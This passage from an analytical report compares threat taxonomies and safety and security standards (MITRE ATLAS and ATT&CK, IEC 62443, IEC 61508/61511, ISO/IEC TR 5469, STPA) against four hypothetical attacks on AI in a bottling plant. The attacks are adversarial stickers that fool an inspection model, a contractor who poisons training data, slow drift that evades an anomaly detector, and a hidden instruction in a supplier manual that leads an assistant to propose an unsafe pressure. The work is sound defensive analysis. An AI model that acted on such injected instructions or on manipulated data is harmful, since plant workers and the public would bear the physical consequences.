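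In the maintenance case, Poison Training Data is the right choice because the contractor changes only the data. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* (AML.T0018) covers only direct changes to the model, such as altering its weights or embedding malware. An analyst might choose that entry by mistake because the contractor wants to change how the model behaves. Investigators would then check the model file, where they would find the output of a normal training run.

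ATLAS directly matches all four cases because it lists the mechanisms and pairs them with countermeasures such as cleaning training data. As with NIST's taxonomy, the match is weakest for the detector case because the readings are true. ATT&CK for ICS partially matches all four. It covers the PLC changes and the physical consequences but has no entry for making a model give a wrong answer. ATT&CK for Enterprise partially covers the maintenance and assistant cases through its techniques for stolen accounts and manipulated data, but it doesn't cover a sticker on a bottle.

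### Where the chain breaks

The fourth column of the table is the weak point in all four cases. ATLAS describes how an attacker makes the model produce wrong output, and the ICS matrix describes what happens to the process. Between these two stages, a PLC or a person acts on the model's output, and neither knowledge base has an entry that fully describes this step.

The closest technique is Manipulation of View, which MITRE defines as manipulating the information that reaches control-room operators or controllers, so that the process may be in a very different state from the one reported. The reported and actual states also differ when an inspection model reports a cracked bottle as sound. But in Stuxnet, the classic example, the attacker falsified the report by showing staff recorded normal readings while the malware damaged centrifuges. In the inspection case, the plant's own software produces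 the wrong report and sends it unaltered.

The difference affects the choice of defence. A plant can protect itself against falsified reports by authenticating messages, which confirms who sent them and that nobody changed them on the way. Authentication would not catch the wrong verdict in the inspection case, because the inspection model itself produced it.

Alarm Suppression has a similar problem in the detector case. It covers attackers who stop alarms from reaching staff, but this detector never raises one. An investigator looking for a blocked message or a changed alarm setting would find neither.

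The mismatch is greatest in the assistant case. The control-room operator who accepts the dangerous pressure is authorised to change it, so the command isn't unauthorised in the sense of T1692.001. User Execution covers attacks that need a person's help, but MITRE defines it as the execution of malicious code, and a proposal to set the carbonator to 5.5 bar contains no such code. Manipulation of Control includes changed setpoints, but it describes the result and doesn't let an analyst record that the operator made the change because of a language model's proposal.

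ATLAS, conversely, covers too little of an attack's physical consequences. Its Impact tactic mentions operational processes, but the harms it describes are often those of a business. In *Erode AI Model Integrity*, for example, an attacker degrades a model until its owner loses confidence in it and has to spend time and money on repairs and manual work. This would fit a competitor who used stickers to make the inspection model reject sound bottles. The technique doesn't cover what happens when a machine acts on the wrong answer.

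Many of the cheapest defences also belong at the missing step. A leak test before the filler, a portable vibration meter, a fixed alarm on the pasteuriser's temperature and a pressure limit in the PLC all work between the model's output and the physical damage. If data scientists use ATLAS and stop at the wrong prediction, while control engineers use the ICS matrix and start at the changed process, each team may assume the other has covered the step in between.

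### Keeping the matrices separate or joining them

There are good reasons to keep ATT&CK and ATLAS separate rather than merge them into a single matrix. ATT&CK's users can generally assume that attackers have used the techniques in it. If MITRE added everything that ATLAS rates as "feasible", a sticker attack demonstrated on a laboratory camera would appear beside techniques used in the Ukrainian blackout, and users would have to check the maturity label for each technique.

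Plants also differ from offices in ways that a common matrix might obscure. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) notes that engineers designed these systems for isolated networks with proprietary protocols, so they didn't build in security. In MITRE's announcement of the ICS matrix, one supporter valued it as a forum for working out how industrial intrusions differ from those in enterprise IT. A control engineer can read through the ICS matrix's 78 techniques. Adding the 227 from Enterprise and about 100 from ATLAS would bring the total to more than 400, most of them irrelevant to a PLC.

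The monthly releases that Cunningham and Dotter report suit a field where new attacks on agents appear all the time. Plants wait a long time between updates, so they would gain little from a threat catalogue that changed every month.

The main argument for joining the matrices is that some incidents cross all of them. An intruder might steal a password in the office, poison the compressor model and stop the production line. An analyst would have to record this in three matrices, and a colleague who searched only the ICS matrix would find a compressor failure with no sign that a model was involved. The separation also affects defence. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, connects attacks with countermeasures through "artifacts", such as files and network traffic. It has pages for Evade AI Model, Manipulate AI Model and Erode AI Model Integrity, but none has any artifacts yet.

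Cross-references could solve much of this without merging the frameworks. ATLAS entries already have a field for the corresponding ATT&CK entry, and MITRE could use it for ICS techniques too, starting with a link from Evade AI Model to Manipulation of View. The step between these two techniques would need its own entry, perhaps called "action on manipulated model output", which would list the controllers and people that rely on a model and the independent checks on their actions.

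Such an entry would be hard to add to ATT&CK, whose current standard of evidence would require a documented incident in which a plant acted on a manipulated model's output. It could be added to ATLAS sooner, as "feasible". Until then, an operator can add the step to its own threat model by listing every PLC and staff member that acts on a model's output and noting what would stop each from acting on a wrong output.

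## IEC 62443 and the claim that it already covers AI

IEC 62443, the main international series of security standards for industrial control systems, requires a risk assessment that divides a plant into parts and examines each one. Operators may therefore already have a place to list every PLC and person acting on a model's output. Some supporters of the series go further and argue that AI poses little risk to a plant that follows it.

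### The parts of the series

ISA and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop the series together, so many engineers call it ISA/IEC 62443. Its parts are written for different readers, as an overview by Proell for an IEEE working group shows. Part 2-1 is for operators, which the series calls asset owners, and part 2-4 is for the companies that install and maintain their systems. Part 3-3 contains technical requirements for a whole control system. The last two parts are for suppliers. Part 4-1 covers secure product development, and part 4-2 covers the security functions each component needs.

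Part 3-2 covers risk assessment. Singapore Standards' *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), a national edition of that part, gives the steps: define the system, divide it into zones and conduits, assess the risk and set a target security level for each, and document the resulting requirements. A **zone** is a group of assets with shared security requirements, and a **conduit** is a controlled communication path between zones.

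"Following IEC 62443" can therefore mean several things. A supplier may meet part 4-1 in full even if the operator that bought its product has never done the risk assessment in part 3-2.

### Seven requirements and four levels

The technical parts build on seven foundational requirements. CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), a European draft amendment to part 4-2, lists them as identification and authentication control, use control (what each user may do), system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and resource availability. (All these documents share a main title, so the part number is the best way to tell them apart.)

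The measures under each requirement depend on a security level from 1 to 4, which reflects the attacker's means. Level 0 has no requirements. These levels are unrelated to safety integrity levels, which describe how reliably a protection system works.

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Casual or coincidental misuse | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
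| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

A zone can have a different target for each of the seven requirements, so its target is a list of seven numbers. The zone meets the target only if

SL-Aᵢ ≥ SL-Tᵢ for every i from 1 to 7,

where SL-T is the target level and SL-A the level the zone actually achieves. Suppose an operator wants level 3 for the integrity of its historian, level 1 for confidentiality and level 2 for the rest. A historian that achieves level 2 throughout misses the target, because its extra confidentiality can't make up for the missing integrity.

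ISCI's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) points out that level 1 measures don't address intentional attacks, and recommends level 2 as the minimum. ISCI created a certification programme for products that meet the standard, so it may benefit from stricter requirements, but its point about level 1 follows directly from the level's definition. All four test cases are intentional attacks, so a plant could fully meet level 1 without any measure meant to stop them.

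Means, resources, skills and motivation also increase together on the scale, but they don't in the test cases. The glass supplier in the inspection case needs only stickers but has a strong financial motive. The relevant skill is fooling a model, which is neither generic nor specific to control systems. The contractor in the maintenance case combines very simple means with expert knowledge of compressors. Two analysts could reasonably disagree about which level fits either attacker.

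### The bottling plant's zones

Zones don't have to follow the Purdue levels. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), a guide to applying the series to the industrial internet of things, notes that the Purdue model describes functions and was never intended as a security model. The bottling plant could have five zones:

- The **safety zone** contains the carbonator's gas shut-off, with its own sensors and logic.
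- The **line zone** contains the PLCs, SCADA system and HMIs for the carbonator, filler, capper and pasteuriser. The inspection model and the anomaly detector run here.
- The **refrigeration zone** contains the ammonia compressor and its PLC. It is separate because a leak could injure people.
- The **site zone** contains the historian, the engineers' workstations and the maintenance model.
- The **business zone** contains email, the document store and the assistant.

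The line and refrigeration zones send measurements to the historian. The contractor logs in to the site zone through a remote-access conduit. Another conduit lets the business zone download manuals from suppliers' websites. When a control-room operator accepts one of the assistant's proposals, a server in the site zone forwards the new setpoint to the PLC. Firewalls block all other traffic.

The cracked bottle with the sticker doesn't use any of these conduits. It enters the line zone on a conveyor belt.

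### Reynolds's argument

Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, told Food Engineering that operators who follow IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasoned that zones and conduits allow only the communication that an operator explicitly permits, so the network will block the AI from communicating outside its zone unless the operator permits it.

The argument has two stated premises, that an attack on a model needs a communication path and that a plant following the standard has only permitted paths. It also depends on an unstated premise, that nothing harmful travels along those paths.

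The argument is convincing for some risks. The article is about AI that vendors build into SCADA and DCS products, and about where the plant's data go. If the vendor's anomaly detector started sending the pasteuriser's settings to an outside server, the firewall around the line zone would block the transfer. Segmentation would also help against the attackers who search the internet for exposed Siemens controllers, because it would take those controllers off the internet.

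The standard also helps in the detector case. An attacker who wants to cool the pasteuriser has to reach its PLC, and the standard restricts both the route to the PLC and the login. If the attacker can't get in, it doesn't matter that the detector would have missed a slow change.

The inspection case contradicts the premise that an attack needs a communication path. The light reaching the camera could count as a path in a STRIDE diagram, but the operator would still have to allow that light.

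### Harmful data on permitted paths

In the maintenance case, the contractor and the model both need to connect to the historian for normal work. Suppose segmentation cuts the number of devices that can reach the historian from 40 to three, including the one the contractor connects from remotely. The historian is now much safer from everyone else, but the contractor's attack still works as before.

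The standard can still make this attack harder through use control. An operator applying it would have to decide what each account may do, and might realise that a contractor who services compressors needs to read old records but not write them. Removing write permission would stop the attack. But if the contractor's job includes writing records, perhaps to enter readings from a portable meter, the permission has to stay.

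In the assistant case, the altered manual arrives through the conduit for supplier documents and the 5.5 bar setpoint reaches the PLC by the approved route, so a firewall log would show only normal traffic.

Reynolds also says that zones and conduits align with zero trust, an approach that checks every request for access, even from inside the network. (Traditional security, as the IEC guide describes it, trusts a user throughout the network once they have passed the perimeter.) But the guide says that the current series doesn't discuss zero trust and that it is not yet clear whether the series will include it.

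Even full zero trust wouldn't solve the problem in these two cases, because the contractor would pass the identity and permission checks each time they wrote a record. Lauren Blocker of the automation company Rockwell, another of Food Engineering's experts, has a more useful suggestion. She warns that unexpected changes to process variables can be a sign of compromise even when they come from authenticated accounts. An alert when a contractor suddenly writes dozens of vibration records would address the behavior, whatever path the contractor uses.

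### Input validation and plausible false data

Defenders of the standard can reply that restricted data flow is only one of its seven requirements. Another, system integrity, includes input validation (CR 3.5 in part 4-2), which requires a component to check incoming data that could affect its security. CENELEC's draft recommends checking syntax, length and semantics, and its examples include out-of-range values and incomplete data.

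A range check works well on the assistant's output, since a PLC limit of 4.5 bar rejects 5.5 bar. In the maintenance case, the result depends on the range chosen. If the check accepts anything the vibration sensor can measure, from 0 to 20 mm/s, all the contractor's records will pass.

A narrower range makes a big difference. In the earlier compressor example, the attacker had to raise the average of 90 healthy records from 2.0 to 2.8 mm/s. Suppose the check rejects any record labelled "healthy" above a limit L. The attacker does best with false records exactly at L, and the number needed is at least

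k = 90 × (2.8 − 2.0) / (L − 2.8) = 72 / (L − 2.8).

With L = 5.0, the attacker needs 33 false records, as calculated earlier. With L = 3.0, the attacker needs 360, four times the number of genuine records, which somebody would probably notice. If L is 2.8 or lower, this attack is impossible.

So a range check can catch plausible false data, but only if its limit reflects how a healthy compressor behaves and not just what the sensor can measure. A narrow limit can also reject true records. If the machine's normal vibration really rises to 2.6 mm/s, a limit of 2.8 mm/s leaves little room for further variation. Engineers would then be tempted to raise the limit, which would help an attacker who falsifies the data gradually.

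The draft doesn't specify how narrow a range should be, and its requirement for input validation is the same at all four security levels. An operator that raises its target from level 1 to level 4 gets stricter authentication and better-protected logs, but no stricter test of whether a vibration reading is believable.

The requirement comes close to describing prompt injection. One of the errors it should prevent is "unintentionally interpreting data as instructions", which is what the assistant does with the hidden line in the manual. But the draft's examples are older attacks such as SQL injection, and the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over to language models. The requirement therefore sets the right goal but offers no method that reliably achieves it. It is also unclear how an evaluator would grade an assistant that ignores most hidden instructions but follows some, since the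 acceptance criterion is only that the component is "resilient against invalid input data".

In the inspection case, the photograph has the right format and size and accurately shows a bottle. An evaluator could interpret "semantics" broadly enough to cover the sticker, but a check that recognised adversarial stickers would itself be a model that attackers could try to fool.

### Integrity checks and approvals

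Part 4-2 also requires integrity checks on stored software, configuration and other information (CR 3.4). These typically use a hash, a short code computed from the data, which changes if the data are altered. If the historian computes a hash of each day's records at midnight, a later check can reveal whether the contractor has since altered or added to them. But the check can't detect a false record written at noon, because the hash already includes it.

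From level 2 up, the draft requires each person to be uniquely identified, which would at least help investigators find out who wrote the records. Part 3-3 at level 3 also requires evidence that would prevent a person from denying what they did. Both requirements might deter the contractor, but neither would remove the false records.

Another integrity requirement (CR 3.6) requires a component's outputs to go to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation, for example by cutting power or holding the last good value. This makes sense for a PLC that an attacker has overloaded. It doesn't help in the inspection case, where the PLC keeps working normally and leaves a cracked bottle on the belt.

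The most useful measure for the assistant case is in part 3-3, which at level 4 requires support for dual approval of actions that could seriously affect the process. The earlier calculation assumed one approver. If a second person independently accepts one in ten of the proposals that the first has approved, the chance of a harmful change falls from 5.7% to 0.57% per question, and the chance of at least one in 12 questions falls from about 51% to about 7%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because both people read the same persuasive explanation.

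### Secure development and supplier duties

Part 4-1 sets out how suppliers should develop and maintain their products. An ISAGCA overview of the series lists threat modelling, secure coding, security testing and update management among the tasks. If a supplier's threat model includes stickers, the supplier has a reason to test the inspection model against them. Suppliers can therefore address AI attacks within this process, but their engineers have to think of the attacks themselves.

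Other supplier duties protect the model as a file. From level 2, a component must verify that an update is authentic and unaltered before installing it. This would stop an intruder from replacing the inspection model on its way to the plant. The rules on malicious code and "mobile code" (outside scripts that run without installation) would also help against model files that contain hidden programs.

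Verifying an update doesn't help if the vendor has unknowingly signed a model that contains a backdoor. The draft amendment to part 4-1, SIST's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), has a requirement for third-party components, which would presumably include a ready-made vision model. But the supplier would still have to test how the model behaves to find a backdoor.

Retraining exposes a bigger gap because, according to the SIST draft, part 4-1's requirements apply to a product's developer and maintainer but not to its integrator or user. In the maintenance case, the vendor may have developed and tested the original model perfectly, but the plant's own engineers retrain it every month. After a year they are using a twelfth version that the vendor has never seen. The engineers have arguably become the model's maintainers and have to follow part 4-1 themselves. Few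 plants are likely to read it that way, so an operator should settle in the contract who tests each retrained version.

### ISA's position and Thermos's reply

ISA's 2025 position paper seems to support both sides. It lists data poisoning, prompt injection and excessive agency among the "genuinely new" forms of attack, and says that AI lacks a well-established assurance regime and clear standards. Yet it describes ISA/IEC 62443 as a comprehensive framework for "current and future security vulnerabilities" in industrial control systems.

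These statements are compatible if "framework" refers to the process. Part 3-2 requires a risk assessment without limiting it to known kinds of attack, so an operator can include poisoning as easily as laptop theft. ISAGCA recommends this in a blog post on risk assessment and suggests looking up poisoning and other threats in MITRE's frameworks. In that sense, the standard covers any future attack that the team knows about, but this is much weaker than a requirement that stops the attack. ISA is the main developer of the series and also sells training, so it has an interest in presenting the standard as sufficient.

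In *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*, Thermos (2026) considers IEC 62443 an effective foundation because it makes operators draw trust boundaries and assign responsibilities. But he argues that a plant can satisfy important security controls and still get unsafe recommendations from a model. One of his examples, essentially the maintenance case, is corrupted historian data that distort a predictive maintenance model.

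One of Thermos's proposals would count data pipelines, model repositories and operator interfaces as part of the system as soon as they influence operational decisions. This would stop an operator from leaving the assistant out of the risk assessment on the grounds that it runs on the business network and isn't a control system component. The assistant proposes setpoints, so it would be part of the system, and the conduit that brings in suppliers' manuals would need its own risk assessment.

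He then asks for four kinds of evidence: a security architecture that includes the model, its data flows and its update routes; tests under realistic process conditions; tests with manipulated data; and continued monitoring after installation. In the bottling plant, engineers could put stickers on cracked bottles and run them through the line. They could also add false records to a copy of the historian, retrain the maintenance model on it and check whether a bearing known to be worn still triggers a warning. None of this requires changing the zones, and it provides information that firewall rules would not.

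Thermos also argues that a model needs stronger evidence before it moves from giving advice to acting on its own. This requirement differs from a security level because it depends on what the model is allowed to do, not on who might attack it. The bottling plant's assistant could be in a very well protected zone and still lack the evidence to justify letting it change a pressure without approval.

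Thermos writes for Palindrome Technologies, a security-testing company that could profit from more validation. Neither he nor Reynolds offers any data. The test cases support Thermos's view, because three of the four attacks work without breaking the rules on who may communicate with whom. But they don't show that such attacks are more common than ordinary intrusions, and Reynolds's advice is sound against those.

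### AI in the newest documents

IEC published its guide to the industrial internet of things, IEC PAS 62443-1-6, in December 2025. AI doesn't appear in its table of contents, definitions or abbreviations, or in those of the 2026 draft amendment to part 4-2. None of the headings in the draft amendment to part 4-1 refers to AI. The part 4-2 draft's clauses on input validation, integrity checks and updates are written for software and data in general.

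A requirement can cover AI without mentioning it. For example, the rule that components must verify updates also applies to model files. The two amendments have the narrow purpose of aligning the standard with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, so the lack of any mention of AI in them doesn't show that the committee considered AI and decided the existing requirements were enough. Both amendments are drafts that may still change, and CENELEC's members could comment on them until 5 June 2026.

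The IEC guide describes the IEC 62443 series as a strong basis for securing connected devices. But many operators didn't know where to start, so the committee wrote 35 pages on how to apply it. AI changes at least as much about a plant as connected devices do, so the same reasoning would support a guide on AI.

Part of that work may already have begun under the name "trustworthiness", which the guide uses to mean that an operator can verify, at the start and continuously, that a service has the expected properties. The guide raises the idea for cloud services, but it would also suit a maintenance model that changes every month. Like zero trust, trustworthiness isn't yet part of the series.

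### The requirements and the four test cases

The table compares the main requirements with each attack. The standard partly matches the maintenance, detector and assistant cases, because it restricts the attacker's way in or limits the effect. Prompt injection comes closest to a direct match, but the standard's wording applies equally to a database and doesn't clearly name the manipulation of a model. The inspection case has no match, because the technical requirements cover neither the delivery of a bottle nor a wrong verdict from a component that is working normally. An operator could still address the sticker in its own risk assessment.

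| Requirement | Inspection | Maintenance | Detector | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zone risk assessment (part 3-2) | Helps if the team thinks of stickers | Can list retraining data as a risk | Can list slow process changes as a risk | Can bring the assistant into the system |
| Identification and authentication | No effect | Identifies the contractor but lets them in | Can keep the attacker out of the PLC | No effect on the hidden line |
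| Use control | No effect | Can remove write access | Can restrict setpoint changes | Dual approval at level 4 |
| Restricted data flow | No effect | Attack uses a permitted path | Can block the route to the PLC | Attack uses a permitted path |
| Input validation (CR 3.5) | Photograph passes as valid | Catches false records only with a narrow range | Catches the drift only with a narrow range | PLC can reject 5.5 bar, but the hidden line may pass |
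| Integrity checks (CR 3.4) | No effect | Catch later changes to old records | Can reveal altered PLC settings | No effect if the manual arrives already altered |
| Secure development (part 4-1) | Supplier may test with stickers | Unclear who tests retrained versions | Supplier may test with slow changes | Supplier may test with hidden instructions |
| **Match** | **None** | **Partial** | **Partial** | **Partial** |

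## Functional safety and physical consequences

IEC 62443 does not address an attack in which a sticker gets a cracked bottle past AI inspection, because the attacker doesn't break into any system. A safety engineer would start with the possible harm, a bottle bursting in the filler next to a worker. The engineer might fit a guard that stops the machine when opened, which would protect the worker even if nobody knew about the sticker.

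Information security specialists judge an attack by its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, whereas safety engineers ask who or what could be harmed. The two assessments can conflict. When the safety system shuts off the carbonator's gas, the plant loses availability, but the safety system has worked as intended. In the detector case, every temperature reading is correct and available while the drink becomes dangerous.

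**Functional safety** is the part of physical safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general standard. IEC (2016) describes IEC 61511 as the version of that standard for the process industries, and IEC 62061 is the counterpart for machinery. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats the basic definitions. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

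### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Process engineers usually look for hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They go through the plant part by part and consider deviations such as "more pressure" or "no flow". For each hazard, they list the possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and rank the risk. In an example from *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020), a chemical reactor overflows because the control system fails or somebody misaligns a valve, and the consequences include two or more deaths.

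If the risk is too high, engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether the plant needs more protection. An independent protection layer is a safeguard that can stop the accident by itself and whose chance of failing doesn't depend on the other layers or on what started the problem. A safety function in the safety instrumented system, such as the carbonator's gas shut-off, is one kind of layer.

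A safety integrity level (SIL) indicates how reliable a safety function must be. At SIL 1, a function that rarely has to act must fail on fewer than one in ten demands. Each higher level, up to SIL 4, divides that limit by ten.

### A worked example

Suppose the carbonator's pressure regulator sticks open once in ten years on average. An AI alarm should warn the control-room operator in time, but this layer fails on one demand in ten. The gas shut-off fails on one in 100. The expected number of accidents a year is

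f = λ × p₁ × p₂ = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

where λ is the rate of the initiating event and p₁ and p₂ are the layers' probabilities of failure on demand. That is one accident in 10,000 years.

If an attacker has disabled the AI alarm, perhaps by poisoning its training data, p₁ becomes 1 and f rises to 0.001, or one accident in 1,000 years. An operator with a target of 0.0001 misses it by a factor of ten. To meet the target without the alarm, the operator would need a gas shut-off that fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, which would raise the requirement from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

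IEC 61511 already limits how much an operator can rely on such an alarm. According to Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*, the operator can claim at most two protection layers in the ordinary control system, with a total risk reduction factor of 100. An AI alarm that runs on the SCADA system would count towards this limit, whatever accuracy its vendor claims. But the limit doesn't account for sabotage, because a disabled alarm doesn't reduce risk.

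### Why the multiplication fails against an attacker

Even 0.001 is too optimistic, because it is based on the regulator still failing at random. An attacker who has disabled the alarm can also raise the pressure. If this happens once in 20 years, these attacks alone cause 0.05 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 accidents a year, five times the original total.

An attacker can also choose when a failure happens. Suppose engineers bypass the gas shut-off for eight hours a year to test it. A random regulator failure has about a 0.09% chance (8/8,760) of happening in those hours. An attacker who can read the maintenance schedule can time the failure for those hours, when the shut-off gives no protection. A layer's probability of failure is an average over time, so it is of little use for assessing the risk from an attacker who can choose the timing.

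Shared sensor data undermine the calculation in a different way. If the AI alarm and the gas shut-off read the same pressure sensor, one false reading could defeat both. Suppose the sensor has a 0.5% chance of missing a rise in pressure, in addition to the layers' other faults. The probability that both layers fail is then about 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.006 instead of 0.001, so f is six times higher than originally calculated. That probability rises to 1 if an attacker controls the sensor.

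IEC 61511 strongly recommends separate sensors, computers and valves for control and safety. However, Tantawy and colleagues point out that many plants still have a data link between the two systems so that they can exchange readings. An intruder can attack the safety system directly or through its trusted data link with the control system.

The case study uses the reactor, simulated on a testbed at Qatar University, with a target of one overflow in a million years. An ordinary LOPA requires the safety function to reduce the risk by a factor of 113. The required factor rises to 500 if direct attacks on the safety system have a 0.3% chance of success and an intruder in the control system has a 4.26% chance of reaching the safety system. If the chance of a successful direct attack exceeds about 0.7%, no factor is high enough to meet the target. Spare sensors and processors guard against random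 faults, but adding them can't meet the target if an attacker can switch off the whole safety function.

The attack probabilities are illustrative. Tantawy and colleagues chose them using their own penetration tests and a vulnerability database, and they consider it impossible to estimate accurately how often attacks will come from the internet. The case study is still good evidence that independence matters, but other plants shouldn't copy its figure of 500.

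### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successors

TR 5469 classifies AI by its role in safety and by how well engineers can assure it. At level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system and either makes automatic decisions (A1) or only supports them, for example through diagnostics (A2). At level B, engineers use AI only to develop the system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the safety system has to act. At level D, isolation prevents the AI from affecting safety.

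The bottling plant's assistant would be at level C, because a bad proposal can trigger the gas shut-off. The AI alarm in the worked example arguably belongs at A2, since the operator counts on it to reduce risk but it doesn't act by itself.

The other scale has three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I technology, while class II needs additional methods. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. Deep-learning models are more likely to fall into classes II and III. In the report's example table, AI at levels A to C may learn only offline, during development. Engineers retrain the maintenance model every month, so it would fit this restriction only if they treated and tested each new version as a new development.

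TR 5469 addresses deliberate manipulation to a limited extent. It distinguishes inputs that break the software from inputs that make a model give a wrong answer while the software works normally. It refers readers to IEC 62443 and other security standards for the first kind, but considers existing standards for non-AI systems insufficient for the second. This is strong evidence against the claim that IEC 62443 already covers AI. TR 5469 mentions stickers on objects and malicious training data, and its countermeasures include adversarial training and a supervision function that takes over when it detects a problem.

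A note then limits TR 5469 to keeping a system safe despite an AI-specific threat and excludes controlling the attacker. In the maintenance case, the report would help engineers plan for a poisoned model, but they would need a security standard to decide who may write to the historian.

Some of its advice also depends on who the attacker is. Protection may be unnecessary if the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers. That exemption wouldn't apply in the inspection case, because the attacker would be the glass supplier and the victim would be the person standing next to the filler.

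A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, according to ANSI's *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure*. Under BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, part 2, which contains guidance, is to include "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. BSI uses the same wording for part 3, which contains examples. Part 1 contains the requirements, but its summary in DIN's *Artificial intelligence - Functional safety and AI systems* doesn't mention security threats. The final text may still cover them. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of part 3 in April 2026.

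The third edition of IEC 61508-1 will connect these documents. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes class II software only in combination with TS 22440. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a mailing-list post about an earlier draft, the chair of the German mirror committee complained that cybersecurity was "essentially completely left out". The new scope answers this only in part, because it requires engineers to consider malicious acts in the hazard analysis but leaves the precautions against them to other standards.

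Voting closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Process operators may wait longer for changes to their own standard, IEC 61511. The set of IEC 61511 documents that IEC issued in February 2026 still contains the 2016 edition of the requirements, with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026).

### Analysing safety and security together

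Many joint methods extend a safety analysis that engineers already know. Tantawy and colleagues cite a HAZOP variant with added security guide words, an FMEA variant that includes vulnerabilities, and several combinations of fault trees with attack trees, which show the routes to a successful attack. In the bottling plant's HAZOP, a team could add "control-room operator accepts a manipulated proposal" to the causes of "more pressure". The team should then check which of the listed safeguards the same attacker could reach.

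System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control instead of a chain of component failures (*RL-STPA*, 2026). That suits attacks on models, where every component may be working as designed. STPA-Sec extends the method to attackers. The table applies its five steps to the maintenance case, following their description in *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026).

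| Step | Maintenance case |
| --- | --- |
| Identify unacceptable losses | Ammonia injures a worker |
| Identify hazards | The compressor runs with a failing bearing |
| Identify control actions | Engineers stop the compressor and replace the bearing |
| Find when an action is unsafe | Engineers don't act, because a model trained on false records gives no warning |
| Set constraints | Engineers may not rely on the model alone to keep the compressor running, and have to confirm its condition with a portable vibration meter |

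The fourth step is especially useful. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with machine learning, includes the lack of an action in its definition of an unsafe control action. An analyst can therefore record the step missing from ATLAS and ATT&CK, in which people or PLCs act, or fail to act, on a manipulated model's output.

Recent work applies these methods to several kinds of AI. *RL-STPA* adapts STPA to controllers that learn by trial and error. Hallajiyan and colleagues automate part of STPA-Sec for medical devices that use machine learning. Their tool treats every connected component as a place where an attacker could insert false data, searches a public database for known vulnerabilities, and uses a language model to write attack scenarios. In tests on five devices, another language model judged 95.3% of the attack steps accurate.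 Only 63.2% of the vulnerabilities the tool retrieved were relevant.

The same idea could help in a plant, but this tool would miss two of the test cases. It would miss the sticker on a bottle because it relies on a database of software vulnerabilities, which has no entry for that attack. It would miss the poisoned training records because it covers only false data inserted during use. Hallajiyan and colleagues also consider industrial control different from medicine because, in industrial control, a single manufacturer typically designs and integrates the device and its cloud software. That isn't true of the bottling plant, whose models depend on a compressor contractor's records and other suppliers' manuals.

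### Consequences that attack taxonomies can't express

AI attack taxonomies don't record the direction of an error. For example, NIST's scheme classifies an attack on a bottle-inspection model as an integrity violation whether it makes the model reject sound bottles, which wastes glass, or accept cracked ones, which may injure somebody.

They also can't be used to record a loss of protection that hasn't yet caused harm. Disabling the AI alarm in the worked example makes an accident ten times as likely, but the carbonator may run normally for years. An incident record that contains only the mechanism and the damage would show a successful attack with no physical consequence. To describe the danger, an analyst would have to add who could be harmed, which protection layer has failed and which layers remain.

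### Can a hard-wired safety system make the model irrelevant?

The best argument against worrying about the model is that a separate safety system limits the harm it can cause. If a mechanical pressure switch cuts the carbonator's gas supply at 6.0 bar, no text the model reads in a supplier's manual can prevent that. TR 5469 supports this kind of design and describes conventional back-up controllers and supervision functions that keep an AI system within safe limits. The US and Australian agencies' joint guidance also calls for fail-safe measures.

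The argument is largely right for the carbonator but weaker for the plant as a whole, because a safety function protects only against the hazard it was designed for. The table lists protections that don't depend on the model, what they leave uncovered, and the grades for the existing functional safety standards and TR 5469.

| Case | Protection without the model | What it leaves uncovered | IEC 61508 and 61511 | TR 5469 |
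| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | Interlocked guard around the filler | Bottles that burst after leaving the plant | Partial | Direct |
| Maintenance | Ammonia sensors that stop the compressor | Lost production, and ammonia released before the shutdown | Partial | Direct |
| Detector | Fixed low-temperature limit that stops the filler | Cooling that stays just inside the limit | Partial | Partial |
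| Assistant | Gas shut-off at 6.0 bar | Bottles that burst at 5.5 bar | Partial | Partial |

The functional safety standards can limit only the effects of an attack. In the detector case, they apply only if the operator treats an underheated drink as a safety hazard and not just a quality problem. TR 5469 directly matches the inspection and maintenance cases. However, it describes adversarial attacks as altered inputs, whereas the detector's readings are true, and its clause on malicious inputs doesn't cover prompt injection.

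Tighter limits aren't always a solution. TR 5469 warns that limits can be so restrictive that the model just imitates them, which removes the benefit of using a model. Simple limits on a controller's output may also fail in processes that respond slowly. If the carbonator's pressure keeps rising for a few seconds after the gas valve closes, the shut-off has to act early enough to allow for that rise.

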